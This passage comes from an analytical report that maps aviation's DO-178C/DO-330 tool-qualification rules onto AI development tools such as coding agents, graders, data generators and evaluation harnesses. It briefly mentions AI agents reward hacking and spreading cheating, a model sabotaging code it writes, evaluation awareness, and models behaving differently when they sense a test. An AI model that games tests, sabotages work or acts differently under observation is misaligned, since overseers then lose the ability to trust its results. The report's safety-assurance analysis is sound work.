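Nobody appears to have published work applying aviation's three criteria to building AI models, so the classification here is an inference from the standards. It assumes that nobody verifies the tool's output, because the criteria apply only when the output is unverified.

Criterion 1 needs new wording to apply to AI development, because it refers to output that becomes part of the airborne software. A trained model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The training code and training data determine those weights but are not literally part of the finished model. A version for AI developers could therefore cover any tool whose output becomes part of the model or the software that runs it, or influences the weights through training. DO-330 offers some support for this, because it requires a tool that could introduce an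 error into a second tool to be qualified to the same level as the second tool.

#### Coding agent

An agent that writes training code falls under Criterion 1. Suppose it writes a filter to remove documents with instructions for making weapons from the training data but reverses a comparison, so the filter keeps those documents and discards the rest of the batch. The program runs without raising an error, and the model learns from the wrong documents.

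The criterion would not apply to the agent in the setting that Zinovyeva and colleagues describe, where developers of car software review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards before they commit it. But if a program does the coding-standards check and nobody repeats its work, that program is a Criterion 3 tool under aviation's rules.

#### Test-writing agent

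Criterion 3 fits an agent that only writes tests. Such an agent can't put an error into the model, but it can write a test that passes when it should fail. One of Pothon's examples of Criterion 3 is a program that turns test cases into test procedures, with credit limited to the objective that the procedures are correct. A test-writing agent often chooses the cases as well, so the developer relies on it for more, but the credit still concerns only the tests.

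If engineers then stop reviewing code because it passes the agent's tests, Criterion 2 fits instead. This is probably more common at AI companies, where many staff say they read less code than they used to. If the agent writes the code as well as its tests, Criterion 1 applies to its code-writing role.

#### Generator of training data

In the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early Claude Opus 4.8. This is a Criterion 1 use, the category for tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software and could introduce an error into it. The close parallel in aviation is a tool that generates configuration data. The main difference is that a superfluous training example may still alter the model's behaviour, whereas an unused variable in generated source code does nothing in flight, which makes the AI case worse.

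#### Model that grades answers during training

Developers often train a model by having it answer questions, having another model grade the answers, and adjusting the weights so that answers with high grades become more likely. The grader resembles a verification tool because it inspects work, but its grades also direct the training. If it gives higher grades to confident answers than to correct ones, the model will learn to sound confident.

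The grader is therefore a Criterion 1 tool under the adapted wording, even though the training program is what writes the weights. The training program can work perfectly and still reproduce the grader's mistake in the weights. The grader is a good example of why DO-178C dropped the name "verification tool". If the developer uses the same grader only to score a finished model, the grader can miss errors but can't insert them.

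#### Evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is a program that gives a model test questions, collects the answers and calculates the scores. It might hide a problem by losing some of the failed answers or counting a refusal as a correct response. Criterion 3 applies if the developer uses the score only as evidence for the property the evaluation measures. If the developer cancels testing by outside experts or releases the model with fewer safeguards because of a good score, Criterion 2 fits better.

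Some uses of an evaluation harness fall between evaluation and training. Chen and colleagues used scores to pick the best of their agents' many methods. The scores didn't change any weights directly, but the harness influenced which model was kept. The more often a developer selects models using the same evaluation, the more the harness acts like a grader, and the stronger the case for applying Criterion 1.

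### A substitute for the software level

The criterion determines only the row in aviation's table, so an AI developer also needs a way to choose the column. The obvious candidate is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company has promised to add safeguards to a model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counted as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. In self-improvement, High meant that the model helped OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI,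 at a comparable cost.

These thresholds are useful because companies already test for them, but they don't separate the less severe levels of harm that a tool rule would need to distinguish. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In aviation, a failure is catastrophic if it destroys one airliner. Both High and Critical would therefore correspond to Level A, and the framework has no equivalents of Levels B, C and D for models below High.

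Timing causes another difficulty. Aircraft engineers assign a software level from the design, before the software exists, so the team knows how to qualify its tools. An AI developer can't measure a new model's abilities until the model exists, and by then the developer has already used the tools for much of the work. The developer would have to forecast the new model's abilities and set the tools' levels from that forecast. If the model turned out more capable than expected, some of the tools used to build it would be underqualified.

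#### Grading a model with no fixed function

A deeper objection is that a general-purpose model has no fixed function, so no one can grade how severe its failure would be. Engineers can list what a flight control program does and ask what would happen if each function failed, but a language model may suggest recipes in one conversation and write hospital software in another. Even ISO's specification for AI in cars leaves hazard analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle, because they know what the AI is there to do.

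One reply is to grade the model by its worst credible use, just as an aviation program that supports several functions takes its level from the worst failure it could contribute to. A use could reasonably count as credible if the model has shown the necessary ability and if somebody who might cause the harm, or the model itself when it acts as an agent, would have the necessary access. A model that stays inside the company would then have different credible uses from one that anybody can download, although it might still have catastrophic ones.

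Grading a frontier model by its worst credible use nearly always puts it at Level A. OpenAI, for example, was already treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology when it released the product in July 2025. The table shows the qualification level each of the five tools would need if the model's worst effect were only major (Level C), and the level each needs when the developer grades the model by its worst credible use.

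| Tool and use | Criterion | TQL at Level C | TQL at Level A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that writes training code | 1 | TQL-3 | TQL-1 |
| Generator of training data | 1 | TQL-3 | TQL-1 |
| Model that grades answers during training | 1 | TQL-3 | TQL-1 |
| Test-writing agent whose tests replace code review | 2 | TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
| Test-writing agent, credit for the tests only | 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
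| Evaluation harness whose scores replace another check | 2 | TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
| Evaluation harness, credit for the score only | 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

With every frontier model at Level A, three of the four columns in aviation's table go unused, and the TQL depends only on the criterion. A generator that produces examples of neatly formatted recipes would need TQL-1, as would one that produces examples of refusing dangerous requests, because both sets of examples adjust the same weights and developers cannot reliably confine an example's effect to its subject. Software separate from the model is easier to exempt. An agent that works on the company's billing page does not touch the model, so its code can have a lower level of its own.

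Safeguards outside the model could lower the required tool qualification level. Pothon summarises a rule from ARP4754A, aviation's standard for developing whole systems, for cases where two independent parts would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe. Under certain conditions, engineers may build one part to Level A and the other to Level C or above, or both to Level B. An AI developer might apply this rule if it had an independent system that reliably blocked dangerous outputs. If the model and the blocking system were both built to Level B, the tools that shape the model would need TQL-2. If the blocking system were built to Level A, the model might drop to Level C and its tools to TQL-3, but the tools that built the blocking system would then need TQL-1. If one coding agent wrote parts of both, the developer would struggle to claim that they were independent.

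The last row of aviation's table raises the opposite worry, that its requirement is too weak. A Criterion 3 tool needs only TQL-5, even for Level A software. This is defensible on an aircraft because DO-178C guarantees that there are other checks around the tool. An AI developer may have only one evaluation for a particular danger, such as a model sabotaging the code it writes. The harness that runs this evaluation replaces no other check, because no other check existed, so a literal reading puts it under Criterion 3. The only safeguard against a catastrophic outcome would then get the lowest level of qualification.

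A version for AI developers would have to close this gap, at least by applying Criterion 2 wherever no later step could catch what a check misses. That would still raise the harness only to TQL-4. ISO 26262 handles the same case more directly. Because nothing else would detect the harness's error, the harness is rated TD3 and classified as TCL3, the car industry's most demanding level.

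## What qualifying a tool involves

Like DO-178C, DO-330 sets out its requirements as objectives. The tool qualification level (TQL) determines how many apply, from 76 at TQL-1 to 14 at TQL-5. Two teams share the work: the tool user, which relies on the tool to build aircraft software, and the tool developer, which made it. They may belong to the same company, or the developer may be an outside vendor. Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues (2021), in *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools*, note that the user is fully responsible for the qualification, although the developer can supply much of the evidence.

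### The steps in order

The tool's user first names the tool in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which explains to the certification authority how the project will comply with DO-178C. The plan also states which process the tool will take over, what certification credit the user claims for it, and the resulting tool qualification level (TQL).

The user then writes the tool operational requirements, which set out what the tool must do in this project. They cover its functions, the computer it will run on, its installation, and how it should respond to abnormal conditions. *TQL-1 Qualification of a Model-Based Code Generator* (Taft, 2016) gives examples from QGen, which the company AdaCore was preparing for TQL-1. QGen translates Simulink models, the block diagrams that many control engineers use to design software, into C or Ada. The operational requirement for the Saturation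 block, which keeps a signal between two limits, prescribes the logic that QGen must generate: an input below the lower limit produces the lower limit, an input above the upper limit produces the upper limit, and any other input passes through unchanged.

The developer refines these into tool requirements, which must describe every function of the tool, including those the user never asked for. Pothon explains that a function with no matching operational requirement becomes a "derived" requirement, and the developer has to show that it doesn't interfere with the outputs the user needs. The tool requirements should also identify the ways the tool can fail and define its response to each, so that a failure doesn't cause a wrong output. QGen's tool requirements list the configurations of the Saturation block that the generator supports, which don't include a block whose upper limit is below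 its lower limit.

Next, the developer designs the tool, writes its code, builds the executable and tests it. AdaCore planned two kinds of test. In the first, testers give QGen a Simulink model, compare the generated code with the pattern in the requirements, and compare the code's behaviour with a simulation of the model. The second kind covers internal steps that testers can't observe from outside, so AdaCore added checks inside the tool to record which test cases had run and whether each intermediate result was right. Customers use a version without these checks, so the testers run everything again on that version and confirm that both versions generate identical code.

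The user then installs the tool in its operational environment, meaning the workstations, operating system and settings that the project will use, and verifies there that it meets its operational requirements. The user also validates the tool, which means showing that those requirements were the right ones for the credit claimed and that the tool meets all the project's needs. If the project's models contain matrices but the requirements cover only single values, the tool could pass verification and still be unfit for the project. DO-178C leaves the validation of requirements to the system engineers, whereas DO-330 makes it part of tool qualification.

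Finally, the user analyses the tool's known problems and submits a summary of the evidence to the authority. *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007) explains that the authority accepts this evidence as part of the aircraft project and does not approve the tool separately.

A commercial tool is usually finished before the user's project begins, so DO-330 lets the vendor write its own operational requirements and verify the tool against them. The user then adds requirements specific to the project, including limits on how engineers may use the tool, and validates the combined set. Vendors often sell their share of the evidence as a qualification kit. Tietz and colleagues list typical contents, such as descriptions of the tool's functions, user instructions, error messages, requirements and test reports.

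### What each level adds

The objectives fall into eleven tables, T-0 to T-10. The counts below come from *Airborne software tool qualification analysis and application based on DO-330* (Zhou, Chen and Zhang, 2023), and the division of work for commercial tools comes from Pothon.

| Table | Subject | Responsible | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-0 | Use of the tool in the project | Mainly the user | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
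| T-1 | Planning | Both | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| T-2 | Development | Developer | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| T-3 | Checks on the tool requirements | Developer | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| T-4 | Checks on the design | Developer | 11 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| T-5 | Checks on the code and its integration | Developer | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| T-6 | Tests of the finished tool | Developer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| T-7 | Checks on the tests | Developer | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
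| T-8 | Configuration management | Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| T-9 | Quality assurance | Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| T-10 | Liaison with the authority | User | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | **Total** | | **76** | **74** | **70** | **38** | **14** |
| | Objectives that require independence | | 35 | 22 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

At TQL-5, the user can qualify the tool without data from the developer. The user treats the tool as a black box, and specifies, installs and tests it. The user must still analyze the tool's known problems, which Pothon concedes may be difficult if the vendor provides no information. The committee kept this requirement because a known fault might limit the credit that the user can claim.

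The quality assurance objectives at TQL-5 include compliance with approved plans, but the planning table has no objectives at that level. FAS's *Inconsistency between Tool Qualification Assurance objectives and Tool Planning process objectives* (2018), an information paper on DO-330, addresses this mismatch.

TQL-4 adds objectives for the tool's developer. The tool requirements must cover every function, and the developer must check them and test the tool against them. TQL-4 has no objectives for checking the source code. Its one design objective concerns protection mechanisms, which matter when a team qualifies only some of a tool's functions, or qualifies them to different levels. The developer must show that the less rigorously qualified functions can't affect the output of the others.

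The largest increase comes at TQL-3, where the developer must also check the design and the code. Above TQL-3, the main change is who does the checking. TQL-1 has only six more objectives than TQL-3, but it requires independence for 35 of its objectives, compared with five at TQL-3.

Taft describes testing at TQL-1 as essentially identical to testing under DO-178C, and Pothon considers the effort for a code generator similar to that for the airborne software itself. But DO-330 has no equivalent of DO-178C's Level A rule about instructions that a compiler adds. Instead, it requires the developer of a TQL-1 or TQL-2 tool to identify the outside components the tool depends on, such as the operating system's file-handling routines, and check how the tool connects to them. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise those components.

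Reliable cost figures are scarce. Zhou and colleagues repeat an estimate from a 2021 survey by Ibrahim and Durak that qualification to TQL-4 or above costs three to ten times as much as TQL-5. Taft's rule of thumb for the highest level is $50 per line of code. QGen had about 100,000 lines, half of which another program had generated, so the rule implies a cost of $2.5 million to $5 million, depending on whether the generated half counts. Neither the estimate nor the rule comes from audited accounts. In a 2007 study for the FAA, *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues heard from several people in the industry that the cost was prohibitive, but could not obtain any cost data.

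### A radar test tool at TQL-5

Companies seldom publish their qualification evidence, because it reveals how their tools work. One public set comes from Rockwell Collins, which simulated a qualification of the model checker Kind 2 under a NASA contract between 2014 and 2016. Zhou and colleagues describe a real qualification project that was unfinished when they published.

The project was transceiver software for a weather radar on a large aircraft, and the software had to meet Level C. The engineers built a program called FPT Tool to send test data to the radar software over a network and capture what came back. The tool needed qualification because it replaced manual testing and nobody directly verified its output. Zhou and colleagues put it under Criterion 2, but their reason, that the tool might fail to detect an error, uses the wording of Criterion 3. Both criteria lead to TQL-5 at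 Level C.

The team wrote a qualification plan and submitted it to the customer and the authority for the first of four project reviews. The team then wrote the operational requirements, covering the tool's functions, installation, operating modes, failures and abnormal inputs. Automated scripts tested the tool, and people reviewed the results.

FPT Tool runs on Windows, whose standard libraries contain many functions that the tool never calls. The team planned an analysis to confirm that none of these could put incorrect information into the tool's files, either directly or through what the screen showed the user. The final summary was due at the fourth review. The case shows that a small team can produce the plans and requirements for TQL-5 by itself, but it doesn't show that an authority accepted the result.

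### SCADE KCG, a qualified code generator

SCADE is a language and set of tools for designing control software, sold by the engineering software company Ansys. Its code generator, KCG, translates a SCADE model into C or Ada. The first version came out in 1999. ANSYS (2017) lists KCG as a TQL-1 tool and says engineers can use it without verifying its output.

*Scade 6* (Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet) describes how the company built the version of KCG for the present language. The specification defines the SCADE language and the simpler languages that KCG uses as intermediate steps. One set of formal rules determines which models are acceptable, and another determines how KCG rewrites each complex construct in simpler terms. The development team wrote KCG from this specification, and an independent team tested KCG against it. KCG has about 50,000 lines of code. The rules for acceptable models take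 up about 100 pages, and the detailed design takes up more than 1,000.

Before it generates any code, KCG runs four analyses and stops if a model fails one of them. They check that values have compatible types, that signals are present when other parts of the model use them, that no calculation depends on its own result in the same step, and that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on an undefined value. Qualification influenced the design of the last analysis. SCADE has an operator that returns a signal's previous value, which is undefined at the first step. No program can determine in every case whether an undefined value will affect the output. A sophisticated analysis could approximate the answer, but the company would have had to justify its conclusions as part of a qualified tool, so it chose a simpler one.

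The company also had to justify its choice of programming language. It wrote KCG in OCaml, which was unusual for a qualified tool in 2005, and argued that OCaml code stayed close to the formal specification, so a reviewer could more easily compare a rule with the code that implemented it.

#### Which checks KCG replaces

As with any qualified generator, the main work that KCG saves a project is most of the source code review, though Colaço and colleagues do not list the checks that the project can drop. Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C* adds that nobody may modify the generated code. A hand-edited file would contain code that KCG didn't produce, so the qualification would not cover it.

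Testing is more complicated. KCG produces only source code, which still has to pass through a compiler, usually an unqualified one. DO-330's guidance for qualified code generators, which Pothon summarises, offers three ways of showing that the object code complies with the low-level requirements, which the model contains:

- The team writes tests from those low-level requirements, as it would for handwritten code.
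- It writes tests from the higher-level requirements that engineers used to create the model.
- It relies on the generator's qualification, together with checks on a representative set of input models.

The third saves the most work, because the team does much of the testing once, during qualification, instead of repeating it for every new version of the aircraft's software. But the team must show that the qualification tests were equivalent to the ones it skips, and that the sample represents the kinds of model the project uses.

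#### What KCG does not check

A small model in Colaço and colleagues' paper counts up by twos to 12, then down by ones to zero. If the system requirement were to count up to 10, the model would be wrong. Its types would still be correct and every value would still have a starting point, so KCG would accept the model and generate code that counts to 12. The qualification is evidence that the code matches the model, so it doesn't cover an error in the model itself.

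Someone has to find this mistake by reviewing the model against the requirements, simulating the model, or testing the program with cases based on the requirements. A team that based all its tests on the model would expect 12 and miss the mistake.

According to Colaço and colleagues, engineers have used SCADE and KCG in about a hundred Level A systems, which is good evidence that authorities accept the approach. However, the number comes from the tool's makers and doesn't show how many translation errors were found in those systems.

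Other companies have qualified generators for narrower purposes. Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017) reports that Thales qualified one to TQL-2 for a Level B project. The generator reads a structured text file and produces source code for a single avionics system.

### Reuse, changes and service history

The FAA and other authorities approve software as part of an aircraft or engine, not as a product in its own right, and they treat tools the same way. A qualification therefore applies to one project. The evidence required also varies between projects, because the TQL depends on which checks the team leaves out and validation depends on what the project needs. If another project uses the same tool to replace more checks, the old evidence may not be enough.

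Much of the evidence can still be used again. Pothon describes three cases:

- **Nothing has changed.** A new project can reuse the evidence if it has the same version of the tool, the same operational requirements and environment, and the same or a lower TQL.
- **The workstation has changed.** The user must show that the environment in which the developer tested the tool still represents the new one, and must reconsider the verification and validation done at installation. The developer doesn't need to be involved.
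- **The tool has changed.** An impact analysis determines which parts of the tool need to be verified again.

*Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (Bhagat and Jingar, 2013) explores using such an analysis to bring an in-house test tool, qualified under DO-178B, into line with DO-330.

A user can also submit service history, the record of how a tool has performed in earlier use. Pothon says credit for service history is very hard to get for airborne software but might be easier for tools. When a team uses such a record to raise a tool from TQL-5 to TQL-4, the record is useful evidence because the team kept its later checks in place throughout. Years of use without those checks would be much weaker evidence, because the tool could have missed errors without anyone noticing. The older rules for development tools similarly allowed a trial period in which the team verified the tool's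 output while it recorded, analysed and corrected any problems.

### The dispute over process evidence

Qualifying a tool doesn't establish the probability that it will produce a wrong result. Kornecki and colleagues made a similar objection in 2007, when DO-178B was still in force. They pointed out that neither DO-178B nor the other standards they examined included ways to measure their own criteria, and they recommended metrics for assessing tools independently.

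Their own experiments show how difficult that would be. Developers built small control systems with several design tools, and the researchers recorded hours of work, lines of code, user ratings and the number of defects in tracing code to requirements. With one class of tools, programs ranged from 480 to 11,200 lines. The sample was too small for statistical conclusions, and none of the four measures estimates how often a tool translates a design incorrectly.

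Defenders of process evidence can reply that testing can't establish the failure rates aviation needs. Aircraft engineers generally aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a team would have to run the program for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take one computer some 340,000 years. The test conditions would also have to match those in service. For a code generator, that means matching the models future engineers will draw, which nobody knows in advance.

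A second reply is that a tool only has to be as dependable as the manual work it replaces, and code reviewers don't have a measured failure rate either. The evidence also includes test results as well as paperwork, since at every level, from TQL-5 up, someone has to run the tool and compare the results with its requirements.

These replies explain why aviation doesn't rely on measured failure rates, but not how much confidence the process evidence deserves. Kornecki and colleagues pointed out that in any assessment of a tool, both the requirements and the verification may be wrong or incomplete. More documentation doesn't necessarily fix either problem. The researchers also reported that some people in the industry defended existing practice by citing the spotless record of airborne software. That record provides little evidence about tool qualification, because the researchers found only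 a few qualified development tools, and most projects had verified their tools' output.

AI developers tend to have the opposite kind of evidence. In the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, benchmark scores measured how the trained models behaved, while the closest thing to a requirement for an agent's code was the agent's own description of its method. Such scores help detect common failures, but the arithmetic that limits aircraft testing also limits them. If a model answers 3,000 independent test questions without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on questions of that kind is below about one in a thousand, but a widely used model may answer 3,000 questions in a few seconds.

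## Whether a language model could be qualified as a tool

Seres and Charrier both doubt that a team could qualify a language model at present, but neither considers each qualification level separately, and no other published author appears to have done so. The argument here therefore comes from the standards. The levels differ a great deal, and the least demanding, TQL-5, requires no evidence about the tool's design.

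### Requirements for a general-purpose model

At TQL-4 and stricter levels, DO-330 requires the developer to describe every function of the tool. AdaCore could write requirements for its code generator QGen by going through the kinds of block in a Simulink model. A general-purpose language model cannot meet the DO-330 requirement because nobody can list all its functions. The same weights review C code and translate poetry, and users keep finding abilities that the developer never planned.

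The user's own statement, the tool operational requirements, can be much narrower. Pothon explains that it must cover only the functions the user needs. For example, a team might use a model only to check source code against the project's coding standard. An ordinary program would give the model one file at a time and accept only a list of rule numbers and line numbers in reply. The requirements would then cover the rules, the programming language, the largest file the checker accepts, and what happens when it can't process a file.

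Seres similarly recommends that model makers train and verify a separate model for each specific use. Seres also warns that a model loses track of important facts when it receives all of a project's information at once. The requirements would therefore have to specify the model's input as strictly as its output.

A team that qualifies only some of a tool's functions normally needs a protection mechanism to isolate them from the rest. Pothon lists techniques such as separating functions in memory or in time and switching off the unwanted ones. These have no obvious equivalent inside a neural network, where the same weights serve every function. But DO-330 requires protection only if the tool has functions that need a level stricter than TQL-5, so the coding-standard checker would not need it.

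The checker also needs a defined response to failure. The program around the model can reject a reply in the wrong format, but it can't detect a mistake in a well-formed reply. DO-330 lets a developer define one general response to abnormal conditions instead of listing each failure, provided extra tests support it. This approach helps more with crashes and unreadable files than with plausible mistakes.

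A narrow use also weakens the case for a language model. If a rule is exact, such as a ban on functions that call themselves, an ordinary analyser can check it and is far easier to qualify. A model is more useful for rules that need judgement, such as one requiring each comment to explain the purpose of the code below it. For those rules, the tool's requirement can only refer to what competent reviewers would decide. Reviewers sometimes disagree, so the team would have to set a minimum rate of agreement rather than a simple pass or fail.

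### Repeatable output

DO-178B allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified, meaning tools that produce the same output from the same input in the same environment. In Order 8110.49 (2003), the FAA called the usual reading of this rule too restrictive and accepted tools with varying output, provided the applicant could show that every possible variation was correct. For example, a design tool might store the same diagram with its table entries in a different order each time. The FAA kept the strict reading for tools that affect the final program on the aircraft.

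No objective in DO-330 mentions determinism, but its tests depend on something close to it. The user tests one version of the tool in a stated environment, and the results are a guide to later use only if the tool keeps behaving the same way.

Language models normally give different answers to the same question, but they don't have to. At each step a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software usually picks among the likely tokens at random, but an engineer can make it always pick the most probable one. Even with that setting, answers differed in practice, and Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

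The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, which can slightly change the result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. In Horace He's test, a model answered the same question 1,000 times with random choice switched off and produced 80 different answers. With new code that kept the order of calculation fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. The reproducible version took 42 seconds to do a job that took 26 seconds with ordinary software.

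*LLM-42* (Gond and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce this overhead. The system generates text the fast way, checks it with a calculation in a fixed order, and redoes any part that doesn't match. Overhead is therefore the main obstacle to repeatability for a team that runs the model on its own machines. A team that uses a provider's public service generally can't control how the provider groups requests.

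A deterministic checker can still be wrong, and if it misses a violation, it will miss it every time. Engineers could reproduce and investigate the mistake, but they couldn't assume that a correct result on one file carries over to a similar one. They can read an ordinary checker's source code and see that it treats all loops alike, so tests on a few well-chosen loops cover the rest. A deterministic language model might pass a file every time, then fail it every time after someone renames a variable.

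### Evidence about the design

A language model consists of billions of weights and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Engineers could review the program in the normal way, but the weights determine nearly everything about the answers. Nobody wrote the weights, and training adjusted them all together, so an engineer can't name the requirement that any one weight or group of weights implements.

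At TQL-3 and above, DO-330 requires the developer to check the design against the requirements and the code against the design. The developer of a language model can't meet those objectives. TQL-4 has no objectives for checking the code, but it requires a complete list of the tool's functions and more detail about its architecture than TQL-5 does. Pothon notes that an applicant may fill gaps in the vendor's data for a commercial tool. That works when the vendor keeps its documents secret or never wrote them, but nobody knows how to produce the missing evidence for a language model.

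Research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, may eventually supply some of the traceability that aviation requires. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses such methods in its audits. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly a given internal state was present and whether it affected what the model did. This is better than a black-box test because it gives some evidence of why the model made a choice. But it starts from an answer the model has already given, whereas traceability in aviation starts from the requirements, covers the entire implementation, and shows that the implementation contains nothing beyond them.

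TQL-5 requires none of this. Charrier asks three questions about AI tools: how their makers trained them, how many false results they give, and whether anyone can explain their decisions. Only the number of false results bears directly on the TQL-5 objectives, because it affects whether the tool does what its user needs.

### Counting error-free trials

Without evidence about the design, a developer has to rely much more on test results. Suppose a coding agent has the same probability *p* of inserting an error in each change it makes, and that the changes are independent. The probability of *n* changes in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that *n* clean changes leave plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

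(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Suppose the developer wants no more than one inserted error per 100,000 changes. It would have to check about 300,000 changes (3 ÷ 0.00001) and find no errors. Even at that rate, a company that merged 10,000 changes a month would expect an error about every ten months. The 300,000 changes needed are more than all the pull requests that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied over 28 months. At half an hour per change, checking them would take 150,000 hours, or more than 80 years of one person's full-time work.

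If the checkers found one error among the 300,000 changes, the results would only support a claim that the error rate is below about 1.6 per 100,000. To meet the target, the developer would need a total of about 474,000 changes with no second error.

The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only half, 300,000 apparently clean changes support an error rate of two per 100,000. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that researchers usually detect cheating by AI agents through human inspection or a language model judge, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds tasks with known opportunities to cheat, so that a program can check whether an agent took one. A developer could similarly plant known errors among the changes and measure how many the checkers find.

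It is also doubtful that the changes are independent. Changes to one project resemble each other, and agents that work together may copy one another's cheating, as Vaid found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Either effect would make 300,000 changes weaker evidence than 300,000 independent trials.

#### Butler and Finelli on the limits of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, is the standard reference on this problem in aviation. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure.

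Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around this. The first is to extrapolate from the falling number of failures as engineers fix bugs, but this needs test times that are just as impractical. The second is to have several teams write versions of the program and combine their outputs by voting, but the benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which testing can't establish at such low failure rates.

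The argument is weaker against AI tools than it appears. A target of one error per 100,000 changes is far less demanding than one failure in a billion flights, and a large AI company could check 300,000 changes if it thought the result was worth the money. The argument applies in full only if the developer wants error rates as low as those aviation requires for catastrophic failures.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini largely agreed with Butler and Finelli. They showed that if engineers know little about a program beforehand, a period without failures gives only about an even chance of another equally long one. Strigini and Povyakalo were more optimistic in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013). They showed that if engineers have good reason to believe a program may contain no faults, successful tests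 can justify much stronger predictions.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose engineers think a tool is equally likely to be one that never makes an error or one that makes an error every 100,000 uses on average. If the tool does make errors at that rate, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 uses without one. After that many error-free uses, the engineers can be about 95% confident that the tool never makes errors, and so expect it to keep working indefinitely.

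This is a good argument for the process evidence that DO-330 requires, because careful development makes the initial belief reasonable. For a small translator with a formal specification, an engineer could defend even odds that no fault remains. The same odds would be hard to defend for a language model doing open-ended programming.

### New versions

Evidence about a tool applies to the version that the team tested. Anthropic's most capable models show how quickly a new version can replace that one. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5 is dated 9 June, and its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 is dated 1 September. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A team would have to check more than 4,300 changes a day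 to get through 300,000 in the 69 days between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

When an ordinary tool changes, an impact analysis limits how much of it engineers must retest. The analysis would be little help with a language model. Further training can alter any of the model's weights, so engineers can't identify an unaffected part.

The product a customer uses may not be a single model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic returns an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, and when they block a biology request, it returns one from Opus 5. The article also reports that version 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1 in early testing. A team that wanted to qualify Fable would have to define the tool to include the safeguards and the substitute models,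 and a change to any of them would count as a change to the tool.

A team can avoid changes to the model by downloading one with open weights, recording exactly which copy it uses, and keeping that copy for the whole project. The team would miss the improvements in later models, but an old model may be good enough for a narrow task.

An AI company trying to build the best possible successor is less likely to accept this. It could argue that earlier versions still provide some evidence about new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) counts experience with earlier models among its reasons for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. It also lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Old results can help engineers decide what to test, but they can't replace tests of the new version.

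Storing test cases reduces the work of retesting, provided the cases don't end up in the next model's training data. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, keeps its test questions private for this reason.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

Tests of an ordinary tool show how it is likely to behave in use, because it runs the same instructions in both cases. Even small differences between the tested tool and the one in use matter in aviation, so AdaCore planned to repeat its tests on the exact version of QGen that customers would use. A language model's output depends on everything in its input, including any sign that the task is a test, so it may behave differently in use.

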